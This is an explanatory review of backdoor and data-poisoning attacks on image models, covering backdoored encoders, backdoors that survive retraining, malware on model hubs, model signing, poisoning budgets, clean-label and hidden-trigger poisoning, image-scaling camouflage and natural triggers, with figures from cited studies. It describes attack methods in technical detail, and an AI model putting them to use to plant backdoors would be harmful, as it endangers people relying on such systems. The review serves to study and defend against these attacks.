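An attacker can alter an image encoder so that any image with the trigger gets almost the same embedding as a reference picture, such as a photograph of a truck, while other images keep roughly the embeddings they had before. When a customer trains a classifier on clean data using this encoder, the classifier learns to label embeddings in that region "truck", so it gives every image with the trigger that label too. The attacker needs no access to the customer's data or training.

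Jia and colleagues tested this on copies of two public encoders, one that Google had trained on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP. They built classifiers for traffic signs, everyday objects and house numbers. The attack success rate was between 98.9% and 100% in every case. With CLIP, the classifiers lost at most 0.4 points of clean accuracy. The success rates include images that already belonged to the target class, which matters most for house numbers. A house-number classifier built on Google's untouched encoder gave the target digit for 32% of triggered images, because that digit was the most common in the dataset.

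The attacker has to guess what the customer will use the encoder for. The method also fails if the customer's classifier misclassifies the reference picture. In one test with three truck photographs, the success rate was 99.7% with the first, 11.6% with the second and 0.2% with the third. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker can avoid this problem by collecting a few more pictures.

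Someone who can only add training data can also backdoor an encoder, though apparently less reliably. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that poisoning 0.01% of a training set was enough to make CLIP give similar embeddings to any two images with the trigger. The data-only attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) succeeded more than half the time with 0.2% of the data poisoned. These experiments differ too much from BadEncoder's for a precise comparison, but being able to edit the encoder is clearly an advantage.

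### When the customer retrains everything

The Swedish detector and the BadEncoder classifiers both kept the part of the model that held the backdoor. A customer can instead retrain every layer, which overwrites much of the attacker's changes. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the customer did this.

One attack is designed to survive full retraining. The attacker collects a small dataset that resembles the customer's, trains the encoder on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, and suppresses the backdoor before releasing the encoder. The customer's clean retraining then brings the backdoor back. In a test on satellite images with 45 classes, the attack's success rate was 0.01% before retraining and 87% afterwards. Four older attacks reached between 2% and 22%. The highest rate in any of the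 tests was 97%.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor lasts because it relies on the same features as the ordinary task, so retraining is less likely to erase those features. This would also explain why the attack depends on a good guess about the customer's data. The researchers prepared one encoder for photographs of house numbers. When the customer retrained it on similar photographs, the trigger changed the answer to the target digit for 45% of images. When the customer instead used handwritten digits, which have the same ten possible answers, the trigger succeeded for 0.04% of images.

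Smaller differences did not stop the attack. In a medical test, the customer retrained the encoder on tissue images from three hospitals and used it at a fourth. The trigger changed the answer from correct to "no tumour" for 72% of tumour images with one type of encoder and 40% with another. A hospital that downloads an encoder and retrains all of it on its own clean images could still end up with a backdoor if the attacker had prepared for that kind of image.

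Researchers have found similar persistence in robot control. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack on models that take in camera images and written instructions and output a robot's movements. The attacker puts the backdoor in the parts of the model that change least when users retrain it. After the model was retrained on clean data, the attack succeeded in 79.8% of real-world tests, compared with 36.6% for an earlier method.

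### Where people get their models

These attacks matter only if builders use models from people they have no good reason to trust. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained image models. It was an editable wiki page with links to 39 models. The download program checked files against published hashes, but 22 of the linked descriptions had no hash. For one well-known model, the hash didn't match the file, and none of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the problem. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but a malicious replacement could have gone unnoticed too.

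Hugging Face, now the largest model-sharing site, hosts more than two million models. Most of its security work concerns malware. Some model files can contain program code that runs as soon as someone opens them, and an attacker can use this to steal passwords or take control of the computer. But a learned backdoor consists only of parameter values and runs no unusual code.

There is good evidence that people upload malware. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) opened and ran 145,000 recently uploaded models and recorded what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, and none among 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle. One posed as a language model and gave a remote attacker control of the machine. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. By August 2026,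 Ali and Case had found another 105 malicious models among 224,000 more on Hugging Face. That is about one in 2,000, and probably an undercount, because their method misses code that doesn't run during the test.

According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners. But when Ali and Case tried four existing scanners on their 41 malicious models, the scanners caught between 29% and 93% of them.

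Builders also keep using models after a scanner has flagged them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that 22.1% of 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models were mentioned in public code on GitHub. People had also adapted the flagged models into 419 new ones. The researchers found no check of where a model came from in the recurring patterns of code that used these models. The numbers overstate the danger, since the most frequently mentioned model was a harmless test file from Hugging Face itself. The "backdoor" category in the database behind the study refers to hidden changes in a network's design, which the BadNets trainer isn't allowed to make.

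None of these surveys looked for learned backdoors, so they don't show how common those are. The closest thing to a known case on a public site seems to be an accident. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a birthday cake picture in a web dataset, which may have acted as an unintended trigger. The researchers recovered a pattern from a public CLIP-style model trained on a related dataset, and it produced the expected wrong answer on 98.92% of ImageNet test images. They take this as confirmation of an unintentional backdoor, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a computer search can also find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor.

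Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures for models, and these now exist. Under a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, a model's publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a valid signature shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also adopted the standard.

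Signatures help only if someone checks them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that checking them was still a manual step when companies load models onto their servers, although calculating the hashes during the download would lengthen it by less than 0.1%.

A routine signature check would stop an attacker from passing off a tampered copy of CLIP as OpenAI's original, provided OpenAI had signed the original. It would not protect against a dishonest trainer, who can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. Customers who buy models from several trainers, as some makers of face recognition systems do, have to trust each of them.

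## How many poisoned images are needed, and why so few can be enough

An outsider who can't run the training can plant a backdoor only through the images and labels they control, usually a tiny part of the dataset. That can be enough. One kind of image-caption model learned a backdoor from 300 poisoned images in 3 million, though a face recognition model did not learn one from nearly twice as many.

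### Why a model learns a rare trigger

Most visual features are imperfect clues to an image's label. In the recycling firm's pictures, a flat brown surface often means "cardboard", but it could also be a plank or a paper bag. The attacker's sticker always appears with the label "cardboard". A model that learns to link the two therefore matches the labels on all of the attacker's examples, with almost no loss of accuracy on other images.

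Random wrong labels can lower a model's accuracy where a backdoor leaves it almost unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tested both on several simple models trained on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits. When 20% of the images had random wrong labels, the accuracy of one model, a logistic regression, fell from 90% to 83%. When 20% of the images instead had a trigger and the same false label, accuracy stayed at about 90% and the attack success rate was 99%. The random labels contradicted what the model had learned about digits, whereas the trigger let it learn a separate rule for the mislabelled images.

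A trigger can also be much simpler than the things a model is supposed to recognise. Logistic regression only gives each pixel a fixed weight for each class and adds up the results, so it struggles with the many ways people write a 4 but can easily learn a mark that always looks the same. With 400 poisoned images (5%), it gave the attacker's answer for 98.6% of triggered digits, although it classified only 90% of ordinary digits correctly. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, saw something similar in face recognition networks trained from scratch. Triggered faces typically began to match each other earlier in training than ordinary photographs of the same person did.

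In models that learn from captions, which part of the model learns the poison can depend on which change is simpler. Training can bring the embeddings of a poisoned image and its false caption together by moving either one, but only moving the image's embedding creates a visual backdoor. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* explains that when the captions differ and the trigger stays the same, changing how the model treats the trigger is easier than changing how it treats every caption.

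The model must also be large enough to learn the backdoor. The same paper tested CLIP-style models of different sizes. One with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with about 30 million learned it every time. None of the paper's poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one. Size seems to matter less when there are many poisoned images, since Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression had fewer than 10,000 parameters.

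### Whether the share or the number matters

It seems natural that adding clean images would dilute the poison. A simplified calculation shows why this may not work. Training programs adjust a model's parameters after each batch, a small random selection of the training images. Consider one parameter, *w*, that raises the score of the target label when the trigger is present and has no effect otherwise. Clean images give the program no reason to change it. Over the whole of training, it grows by roughly

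$$\underbrace{\frac{EN}{B}}_{\text{number of steps}} \times \; \underbrace{\eta\,\frac{m}{N}\,(1-p)}_{\text{average growth per step}} \;=\; \frac{\eta E m}{B}\,(1-p)$$

Here *m* of the *N* training images are poisoned, *B* is the batch size, *E* is the number of passes through the dataset, η is the step size, and *p* is the probability that the model already gives the target label on a poisoned image.

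The size of the dataset, *N*, cancels out. With a larger clean dataset, each batch contains fewer poisoned images, but each pass takes more batches. If the recycling firm went from 50,000 images to 500,000, its model would still see each of the attacker's 250 images once per pass.

The factor 1 − *p* helps explain why clean-label poisoning, in which every altered image still has a label that looks right, tends to need more images. If the picture under the sticker shows cardboard, the model already gives "cardboard" a high probability, so the sticker can reduce the loss only slightly.

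The calculation leaves out anything that weakens the trigger's effect between appearances. Many builders discourage memorising by shrinking every parameter a little at each step, a method called weight decay. If each step reduces *w* by a fraction ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay, then *w* stops growing when the gain and the loss are equal:

$$w = \frac{m}{N}\cdot\frac{1-p}{\lambda}$$

Now the share *m*/*N* matters, so either the number of poisoned images or their share could decide the outcome, depending on how strongly and for how long training erodes what the model has learned. Real networks must also learn to detect the trigger, so answering the question requires experiments.

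Many studies report only the share of images that were poisoned, and they don't all calculate it the same way. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a poisoning rate of 10% means 10% of the images in the target class. For a set of about 4,000 flower photographs in five classes, that came to between 67 and 98 images, or about 2% of the whole set. At this rate, the attack success rate still varied widely with the trigger and the network, so even the number of poisoned images is of little use without those details.

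Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, showed that describing an attack by the percentage of images poisoned can be misleading. They kept that percentage at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to all 50,000 in CIFAR-10. All four attacks in the table below altered images slightly and left the labels unchanged. The last two have no trigger and aim to change the model's answer to one particular image. The figures are success rates in percent.

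| Attack | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 300 of 30,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 6 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 92 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26 | 50 | 55 | 59 | 53 |
| Feature collision | 46 | 63 | 72 | 72 | 78 |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 88 | 82 | 55 | 26 |

The clean-label backdoor looked harmless when tested on a dataset of 10,000 images but nearly certain to work on one of 50,000, while the convex polytope attack did worse on the larger dataset. The two attacks' results can't be compared with each other because each attack had its own network and training method. The experiment shows that the share of poisoned images alone doesn't predict success. It doesn't show that the number alone does, because the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset changed together.

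The 92% success rate also depends heavily on how the model is trained. In a similar test with 500 poisoned images, the clean-label backdoor succeeded 86% of the time. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added common training steps, including random flips and crops, its success rate fell to 1%, and the hidden-trigger backdoor's fell from 69% to 11%. Even several hundred images were therefore enough for these two attacks only under favourable conditions.

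A more direct test keeps the number of poisoned images fixed and changes only the amount of clean data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* ran this test on CLIP-style models, using captioned web photos and giving the poisoned images false captions. In its main test, 300 poisoned images in 3 million (0.01%) gave an attack success rate of about 50%. The researchers then trained on smaller datasets and, to save computing time, measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the embeddings of triggered images became.

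With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million, although the poisoned share of the dataset fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75, the backdoor kept its strength in datasets of up to a million images but was weaker at 2 and 3 million. In this range, the number of poisoned images mattered more than their share, though dataset size still had an effect when that number was very small.

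Making the same kind of model misread a single chosen picture was much easier than planting a backdoor. Three poisoned examples in 3 million worked 40% of the time. A model can memorise one picture, but a backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never seen.

Triggers in captions may need even less poison. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP-style models on a million image-caption pairs, some of them poisoned so that any text search containing a certain word or sentence would return pictures of boats. On one dataset, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs (0.005% to 0.0075%) put a boat in the top five results more than 80% of the time, compared with under 3% for a clean model. The models learned the backdoors within the first two or three of ten passes through the data. This attack would manipulate an image search rather than fool a camera, but it shows how few examples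 a model trained on captions can learn from.

Research on language models has produced similar results. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success in initial training depended only on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number mattered and the share did not, but about 1,000 examples were needed before a backdoor commonly took hold.

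### Thousands of target labels at once

An attacker who wants to make a model output any class they choose needs a trigger for every class, which may require far more poisoned images than targeting a single class. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) reduced the number needed by giving similar classes similar triggers, so that an image poisoned for one class also helped the model learn the triggers for others. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 2,000 poisoned images (0.16% of the training set) gave an average attack success rate of 80% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

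They then put 12,000 poisoned images into each of three larger datasets:

| Classes | Training images | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 million | 0.40% | 6 | 99.7% |
| 4,000 | 5.5 million | 0.22% | 3 | 91.8% |
| 6,000 | 7.8 million | 0.15% | 2 | 47.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the last row as controlling a model with 6,000 classes by poisoning 0.15% of its data, but the attack failed slightly more often than it worked. The table doesn't disprove the idea that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share. Success halved while the number stayed at 12,000, but the number of poisoned images for each class also fell, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dilution from that of having too few examples for each label.

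Schneider and colleagues also tested triggers that had nothing in common, and these worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with five poisoned images per class and 100% of the time with eight. The model learned these triggers only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to memorise its training images. When each trigger has only a few examples, a builder who stops training early may therefore avoid the backdoor without knowing it was there.

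The triggers that shared features gave no such protection, since the model learned them gradually along with its ordinary task. These triggers also make it risky to check only the most sensitive classes. In one test, the researchers poisoned a single image in each of 100 classes. As they increased the amount of poison in the other 900 classes, the attack success rate on those 100 rose from almost nothing to over 70%.

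### A threshold in a face recognition model

Le Roux and colleagues found that a backdoor attack on a face recognition network became much less successful when they poisoned too few training images. The attack was meant to make the network match any two people wearing the trigger. The training set, MS1MV2, has about 5.8 million images. With 0.05% of them poisoned, or roughly 2,900 images, the attack success rate was between 99.5% and 100% on seven sets of test faces. With 0.01% poisoned, or roughly 580 images, it was between 0.4% and 4.2%.

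They think that at the lower rate, the network forgot the trigger between poisoned faces and so never learned it. Each batch contained 1,024 faces, so a poisoned face appeared on average once every two batches at the higher rate and about once every ten batches at the lower rate.

The gaps can't be the problem merely because they exist. For a poisoning rate β, the probability that a batch contains no poisoned face is

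$$(1-\beta)^{1024}$$

At the poisoning rate that worked, about 60% of batches contained no poison, yet the network learned the backdoor almost perfectly. At the rate that failed, about 90% contained none. If forgetting explains the failure, the network must have retained the backdoor across gaps of two or three batches but not ten.

Other models have coped with much longer gaps:

| Model | Poisoned examples | Average per batch | Result |
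|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition (Le Roux and colleagues) | about 2,900 of 5.8 million | 0.5 | 99.5–100% success |
| Face recognition (Le Roux and colleagues) | about 580 of 5.8 million | 0.1 | 0.4–4.2% success |
| CLIP-style, trigger in the image | 300 of 3 million | 0.1 | about 50% success |
| CLIP-style, trigger in the caption (Yao and colleagues) | 75 of 1 million | 0.04 | chosen kind of picture in the top five over 80% of the time |
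| ImageNet classifier, unrelated triggers (Schneider and colleagues) | 8 of 1.28 million for each trigger | 0.0008 | 100% success |

The first CLIP-style model had the same poisoning rate and batch size as the face model whose backdoor failed, yet its own backdoor worked about half the time. In the ImageNet classifier, each trigger appeared about once in 1,250 batches. The triggers looked broadly alike, so training on one may have helped the network detect the others, but it still had to learn which label went with each.

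Forgetting may well have happened in the face model, but these results suggest that it isn't a general limit. One important difference is that Le Roux and colleagues took a network that could already recognise faces and retrained it on poisoned data, using smaller steps than in the original training, while the models in the last three rows learned everything from scratch. If a network already separates people well, a few hundred examples may be too few to teach it to treat different people as the same person. The researchers changed the poisoning rate but not the batch size, so their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from forgetting.

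They also tested only one network and one trigger in this way, and no rate between 0.01% and 0.05%. Chen and colleagues had already backdoored a different kind of face recognition model with about 50 images in 600,000, a rate below 0.01%, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.05% as a safe level for other models. Le Roux and colleagues sensibly advise builders to use large datasets and limit the number of images per person, which restricts how many examples an attacker can attach to one identity.

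### Which backdoors need a high poisoning rate

Laboratory studies often poison 5% to 25% of the data, but an attack doesn't necessarily need that much, since researchers often choose a high rate for convenience. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 5% in their main tests, and the backdoor still worked at 0.05%. Khan and Abusaqer tried nothing below 5%, so their results don't show how much their models needed. Critics of this research often point out the high rates, which are a good reason to doubt that a particular study describes a realistic attack.

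Some attacks seem to need more poisoned images. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) retrained LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on poisoned data. Several visual triggers that worked poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% became reliable at about 5%. *CIS-BA* (2025) used an ordinary scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead, as the trigger for an object detector, and found that the attack's success kept rising until the poisoning rate reached about 0.9%. *RPP* (2026) achieved a success rate above 95% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but its dataset was extremely unbalanced, with far more images of some classes than of others.

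The results at poisoning rates of about 0.01% or less mostly come from models trained from scratch on very large datasets, with false labels or captions and a fixed trigger. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, attacks that used correct labels were much less reliable, even at 1%. Attacks on an existing model through retraining can also need a higher rate, but the datasets for this are often small. Five percent of a 2,000-image dataset is only 100 images, which a contractor who supplied the pictures could easily include, though they would be hard to slip in through a web crawl.

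For web data, getting enough poisoned images with the right label may be harder than getting control of enough images. In CC-3M, the dataset used for the 300-image attack, $1,000 spent on expired domains would have bought control of nearly nine times that many images. But the buyer couldn't have changed the captions, and few of them would mention the attacker's target. Yao and colleagues found that for more than half of ImageNet's classes, a set of a million image-caption pairs had too few suitable captions to supply even 30 poisoned examples.

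Image searches draw each class from many sites. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the top site for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of them. In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, an attacker who controlled a tenth of the images in one class would control only 0.01% of the dataset.

Attackers who write their own captions or labels can avoid this limit. Attackers who use related triggers across many classes can partly avoid it, because not every poisoned image has to carry the attacker's target label.

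## Whether people checking the images would notice the poison

Dirty-label poisoning leaves visible evidence. A reviewer who opened one of the attacker's pictures in the recycling firm's data might find that it showed a glass bottle with a sticker on it but was labelled "cardboard". Wang and colleagues expect buyers of outsourced data to reject such pictures and blame the supplier. Whether this protects a dataset depends on how many pictures someone checks and whether the attacker needs false labels.

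### What a random audit would find

Suppose that *m* of a dataset's *N* images are poisoned and a reviewer checks *n* images at random. The chance that at least one of them is poisoned is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{m}$$

With 100 poisoned images in a million, a reviewer who checks 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, they would need to check about 3*N*/*m* images, where *N* is the total number of images and *m* is the number poisoned. The table applies this formula to this case and to three attacks from earlier sections.

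| Dataset | Poisoned images | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling firm, 50,000 images | 250 | 99.4% | 600 |
| One million images | 100 | 9.5% | 29,500 |
| Captioned web photos, 3 million | 300 | 9.5% | 29,800 |
| LAION-400M, one target picture | 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.2 million |

At five seconds an image, the recycling firm could finish its check in under an hour. The check would take about 41 hours for the million-image dataset, which a company could afford, but about 1,700 hours for LAION-400M.

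A checker who sees a poisoned image may also fail to recognise the attack, because one mislabelled bottle looks like an ordinary mistake. The sticker becomes suspicious only when it appears again with the same wrong label. If someone checks 1,000 random images from the million-image dataset, the chance of seeing two or more of the 100 poisoned ones is about 0.5%.

Reviewers can find many more poisoned images by starting with the least plausible labels than by checking images at random. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, whereas 300 random images would include 0.6 on average.

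Twenty mislabeled images with the same mark would be hard to overlook. But deleting only those 20 would leave 80 poisoned images in the dataset, and Turner and colleagues found that about 75 were enough for an effective dirty-label backdoor. The ranking is therefore more useful for detecting an attack than for removing the poisoned images.

### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

An attacker can avoid false labels by putting the trigger only on images that belong to the target class. On its own, this rarely works, because the model can recognise those images without the trigger. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on 1,250 correctly labelled images in CIFAR-10, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

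The researchers altered the pictures slightly before adding the trigger. A person could still see what each picture showed, but a model found it harder to recognise, so the trigger became the easiest clue to the label. With 75 such images (0.15% of the training set), the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the target classes, and accuracy on clean images didn't noticeably change. Throughout training, the model's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and high without it, which is good evidence that the model was relying on the trigger.

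The mark in that test was plainly visible. With a fainter mark, 75 images were no longer enough, but 300 were. Random flips and crops made the original trigger almost useless until the researchers redesigned it. In the main tests, the attacker knew the design of the victim's network and how the victim would train it.

### Poison that doesn't contain the trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data. In one test, the poisoned pictures showed Scottish deerhounds and were labelled correctly, and the trigger was meant to make the model mistake coffeepots for deerhounds.

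The attack exploits the difference between what people see and how a network represents an image. The attacker makes small changes to a deerhound photo until a particular pretrained network gives it almost the same embedding as a coffeepot with the trigger. A builder who adapts that network trains its last layer to label such embeddings "deerhound". When the attacker later shows the model a coffeepot with the trigger, the image's embedding falls in the same region, so the model labels it "deerhound".

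Saha and colleagues tested hidden triggers on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned images in a training set of 1,700 (5.9%). Accuracy on triggered images was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean model, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98.2%. Mislabelled images with a visible trigger lowered accuracy to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective. But these models chose between only two classes, which makes the attack easier. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, 400 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 36%, and 1,000 gave 63%.

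The attacker must know which pretrained network the builder will use, and the builder must leave most of it unchanged. In another test, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50% to 65% when the builder retrained the last three layers instead of one. The attack almost always fails if the builder trains the whole network from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and measured a success rate of about 4%. Turner and colleagues' attack did no better when its changes to the images had to be equally faint.

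*Sleeper Agent* presents a hidden-trigger attack that works on networks trained from scratch. Every training image pushes the model's parameters in some direction. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that they push the parameters in nearly the same direction as mislabelled images containing the trigger would. The attacker calculates these changes on a substitute network, without access to the victim's.

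| Conditions | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, substitute has the same design as the victim's network | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 85% |
| Same, with fewer poisoned images | 50 of 50,000 (0.1%) | 25% |
| Same as the first row, with changes half as strong | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 37% |
| Victim's design unknown, one substitute | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 30% |
| Victim's design unknown, several substitutes | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 54% |
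| ImageNet, same design | about 640 of 1.28 million (0.05%) | 44% |

Each figure is an average, and Souri and colleagues warn that success ranged from nearly complete to very low, depending partly on the classes involved. The trigger also worked on only one class of image at a time. In the first row, the attacker could choose the most influential images to alter, and when it couldn't, the success rate fell from 85% to 59%. An outsider who controls a few expired domains has far fewer images to choose from.

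### Whether people can see the changes

In most of these tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Souri and colleagues cite evidence that people can spot poisoned images effectively, even though researchers often call changes of this size imperceptible, so they also tested weaker changes. Halving the limit cut the success rate by more than half, so an attacker may have to choose between a backdoor that works well and changes that nobody can see.

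Some newer methods seem to hide their changes better. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people learned what triggers typically look like and tried to pick one poisoned image from each group of five, but did no better than chance. The volunteers in *Megatron* (2024) had an easier task because they saw each poisoned image beside the original. For about half of the pairs, they still picked the right one less than 48% of the time.

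A real reviewer would have no original to compare against and might not know that anything was wrong. But each study tested only its own attack, so neither shows that clean-label poison is invisible in general.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Attackers can also show the reviewer and the model different pictures. A vision model usually takes images of one fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the training program first shrinks each photo. Most shrinking methods use only a small fraction of the original pixels, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. The simplest one copies a single original pixel for each pixel in the small version. For a photo of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the share it uses is

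$$\frac{224^2}{1024^2} \approx 4.8\%$$

Shrinking a photo to the model's input size can use only about 5% of its pixels. Someone who alters just those pixels can control the image the model trains on, while a person looking at the full-size photo mostly sees the other 95%. A reviewer might approve a portrait of Alice labelled "Alice", while the model trains on a picture of Bob with the trigger under the same label. Because that label is wrong for the shrunken image, the attack works like ordinary dirty-label poisoning and doesn't have the usual weaknesses of correctly labelled poison.

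Earlier versions of this camouflage worked only if the attacker guessed the exact size of the model's input. Wang and colleagues' method, OmClic, hides several pictures in one photo, each of which appears when the photo is resized to a different input size. They tested it on three datasets, including one with 4,921 training pictures of 60 people's faces. The attack succeeded 100% of the time at all three input sizes, and accuracy on clean images was about the same as without the attack. They report that six camouflaged pictures were enough for the attack to work in the face recognition test.

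Hiding more pictures in a photo leaves more visible traces. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, face photos 448 pixels wide scored 0.74 with one hidden picture and 0.47 with three. The traces were less visible in larger photos, which scored 0.91 and 0.66 at 1,024 pixels.

People who know about the trick still find it hard to spot. In a survey reported in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024), participants who had just learned about it found more of the altered images but missed many and flagged harmless ones. Software may not help much either, since *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) found that existing detectors for these attacks failed when the attacker used scaling to poison training data.

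But the hidden picture appears only if the builder shrinks the photo with the method the attacker expected. When Wang and colleagues used a different method, the small version looked like the original photo. A builder can switch to a method that averages all the pixels, although this is slower. Wang and colleagues also assume that nobody looks at the images after shrinking. A reviewer who checked the small versions would see Bob labelled "Alice" and have the same chance of finding the poison as in any other dirty-label attack.

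### Triggers that nobody planted

Some triggers need no editing because they are ordinary objects already in the photos. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) looked for objects, such as jeans, fences and wheels, that appear in many photos in ImageNet and Open Images, another public collection. An attacker could poison these photos just by changing their labels. A reviewer could still notice the false labels. If 20% of the images were poisoned, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one poisoned image about 99% of the time.

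A dataset is hardest to review when its labels are correct too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for triggers that worked on three ordinary, unpoisoned ImageNet networks. The same triggers also worked on other networks trained on ImageNet, which suggests that the weakness came largely from the dataset. However, the researchers found these triggers by probing trained models, much as someone making adversarial examples would.

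Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski showed in *Statistical Adversaries* (July 2026) that the dataset alone can be enough to find such weaknesses. They looked for patterns in ImageNet that were strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to discard coincidences, and added the remaining patterns to images. The models' predictions shifted as expected, and the effect carried over to networks of different designs.

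These patterns are statistical regularities, not objects like the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues used. They also seem much weaker than a planted trigger. They moved the chosen label up the model's ranking but didn't consistently make it the top answer, and the attack success rate measures how often the label comes first. Still, nobody could find these patterns by checking pictures one at a time, because every picture is genuine and every label is right. The problem is how often certain patterns and labels occur together across the collection.

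Whether such a weakness counts as a backdoor is disputed. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the tennis ball would qualify under most definitions. They measure the strength of any feature by how much one more training example changes the model:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Here *g*(*k*) is how strongly, on average, the model favours the correct label for images with the feature when *k* training images contain it. For images with a planted trigger, "correct" means the label the attacker gave them. The formula does not depend on who put the feature there. If a natural feature is stronger than a planted one, an attacker would do better to use the natural one, so a defender has little reason to remove only the planted one.

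This is a good argument for taking natural triggers seriously, but a weaker one for calling them backdoors. The attacker has to use an existing link instead of choosing one, as with an adversarial example. The remedies also differ, because a builder can delete planted images and retrain, but a model that has to recognise tennis balls needs pictures of them. "Natural weaknesses" therefore seems a clearer name for these features. Mandal and colleagues recommend that dataset audits look for them as possible routes of attack, as well as sources of bias.

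## How exposed face recognition is

Attackers have an obvious reason to plant a backdoor in a face recognition system, because one false match can unlock a door. But many of the experiments tested a simpler kind of system than those in common use.

### Experiments with a fixed list of people

In closed-set recognition, the model chooses among a fixed list of people who were all in its training data. In 2017, Chen and colleagues imagined a company that used such a model instead of staff badges. The attacker wanted to be recognized as an employee who could enter most rooms, and knew neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data. With about 50 poisoned images among roughly 600,000, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Five poisoned images were enough for a narrower attack, in which the model misidentified only one chosen picture and others very similar to it.

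The researchers also tried real reading glasses in front of a camera. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) called those results mixed, noted that they came from a small set of images, and ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 phone photos of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven ordinary objects. They then retrained the last layers of three face-recognition networks to recognise the volunteers. The poisoned photos showed people wearing one of the objects, and all were labelled with the same volunteer's name.

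The table gives percentages. The first three columns show the attack success rate on each network when 25% of the training photos were poisoned.

| Object worn | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy of the three | VGG16, attacker supplies 10 of 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 | 96 | 98 | 90 | 85 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Outline tattoo | 99 | 95 | 99 | 90 | 97 |
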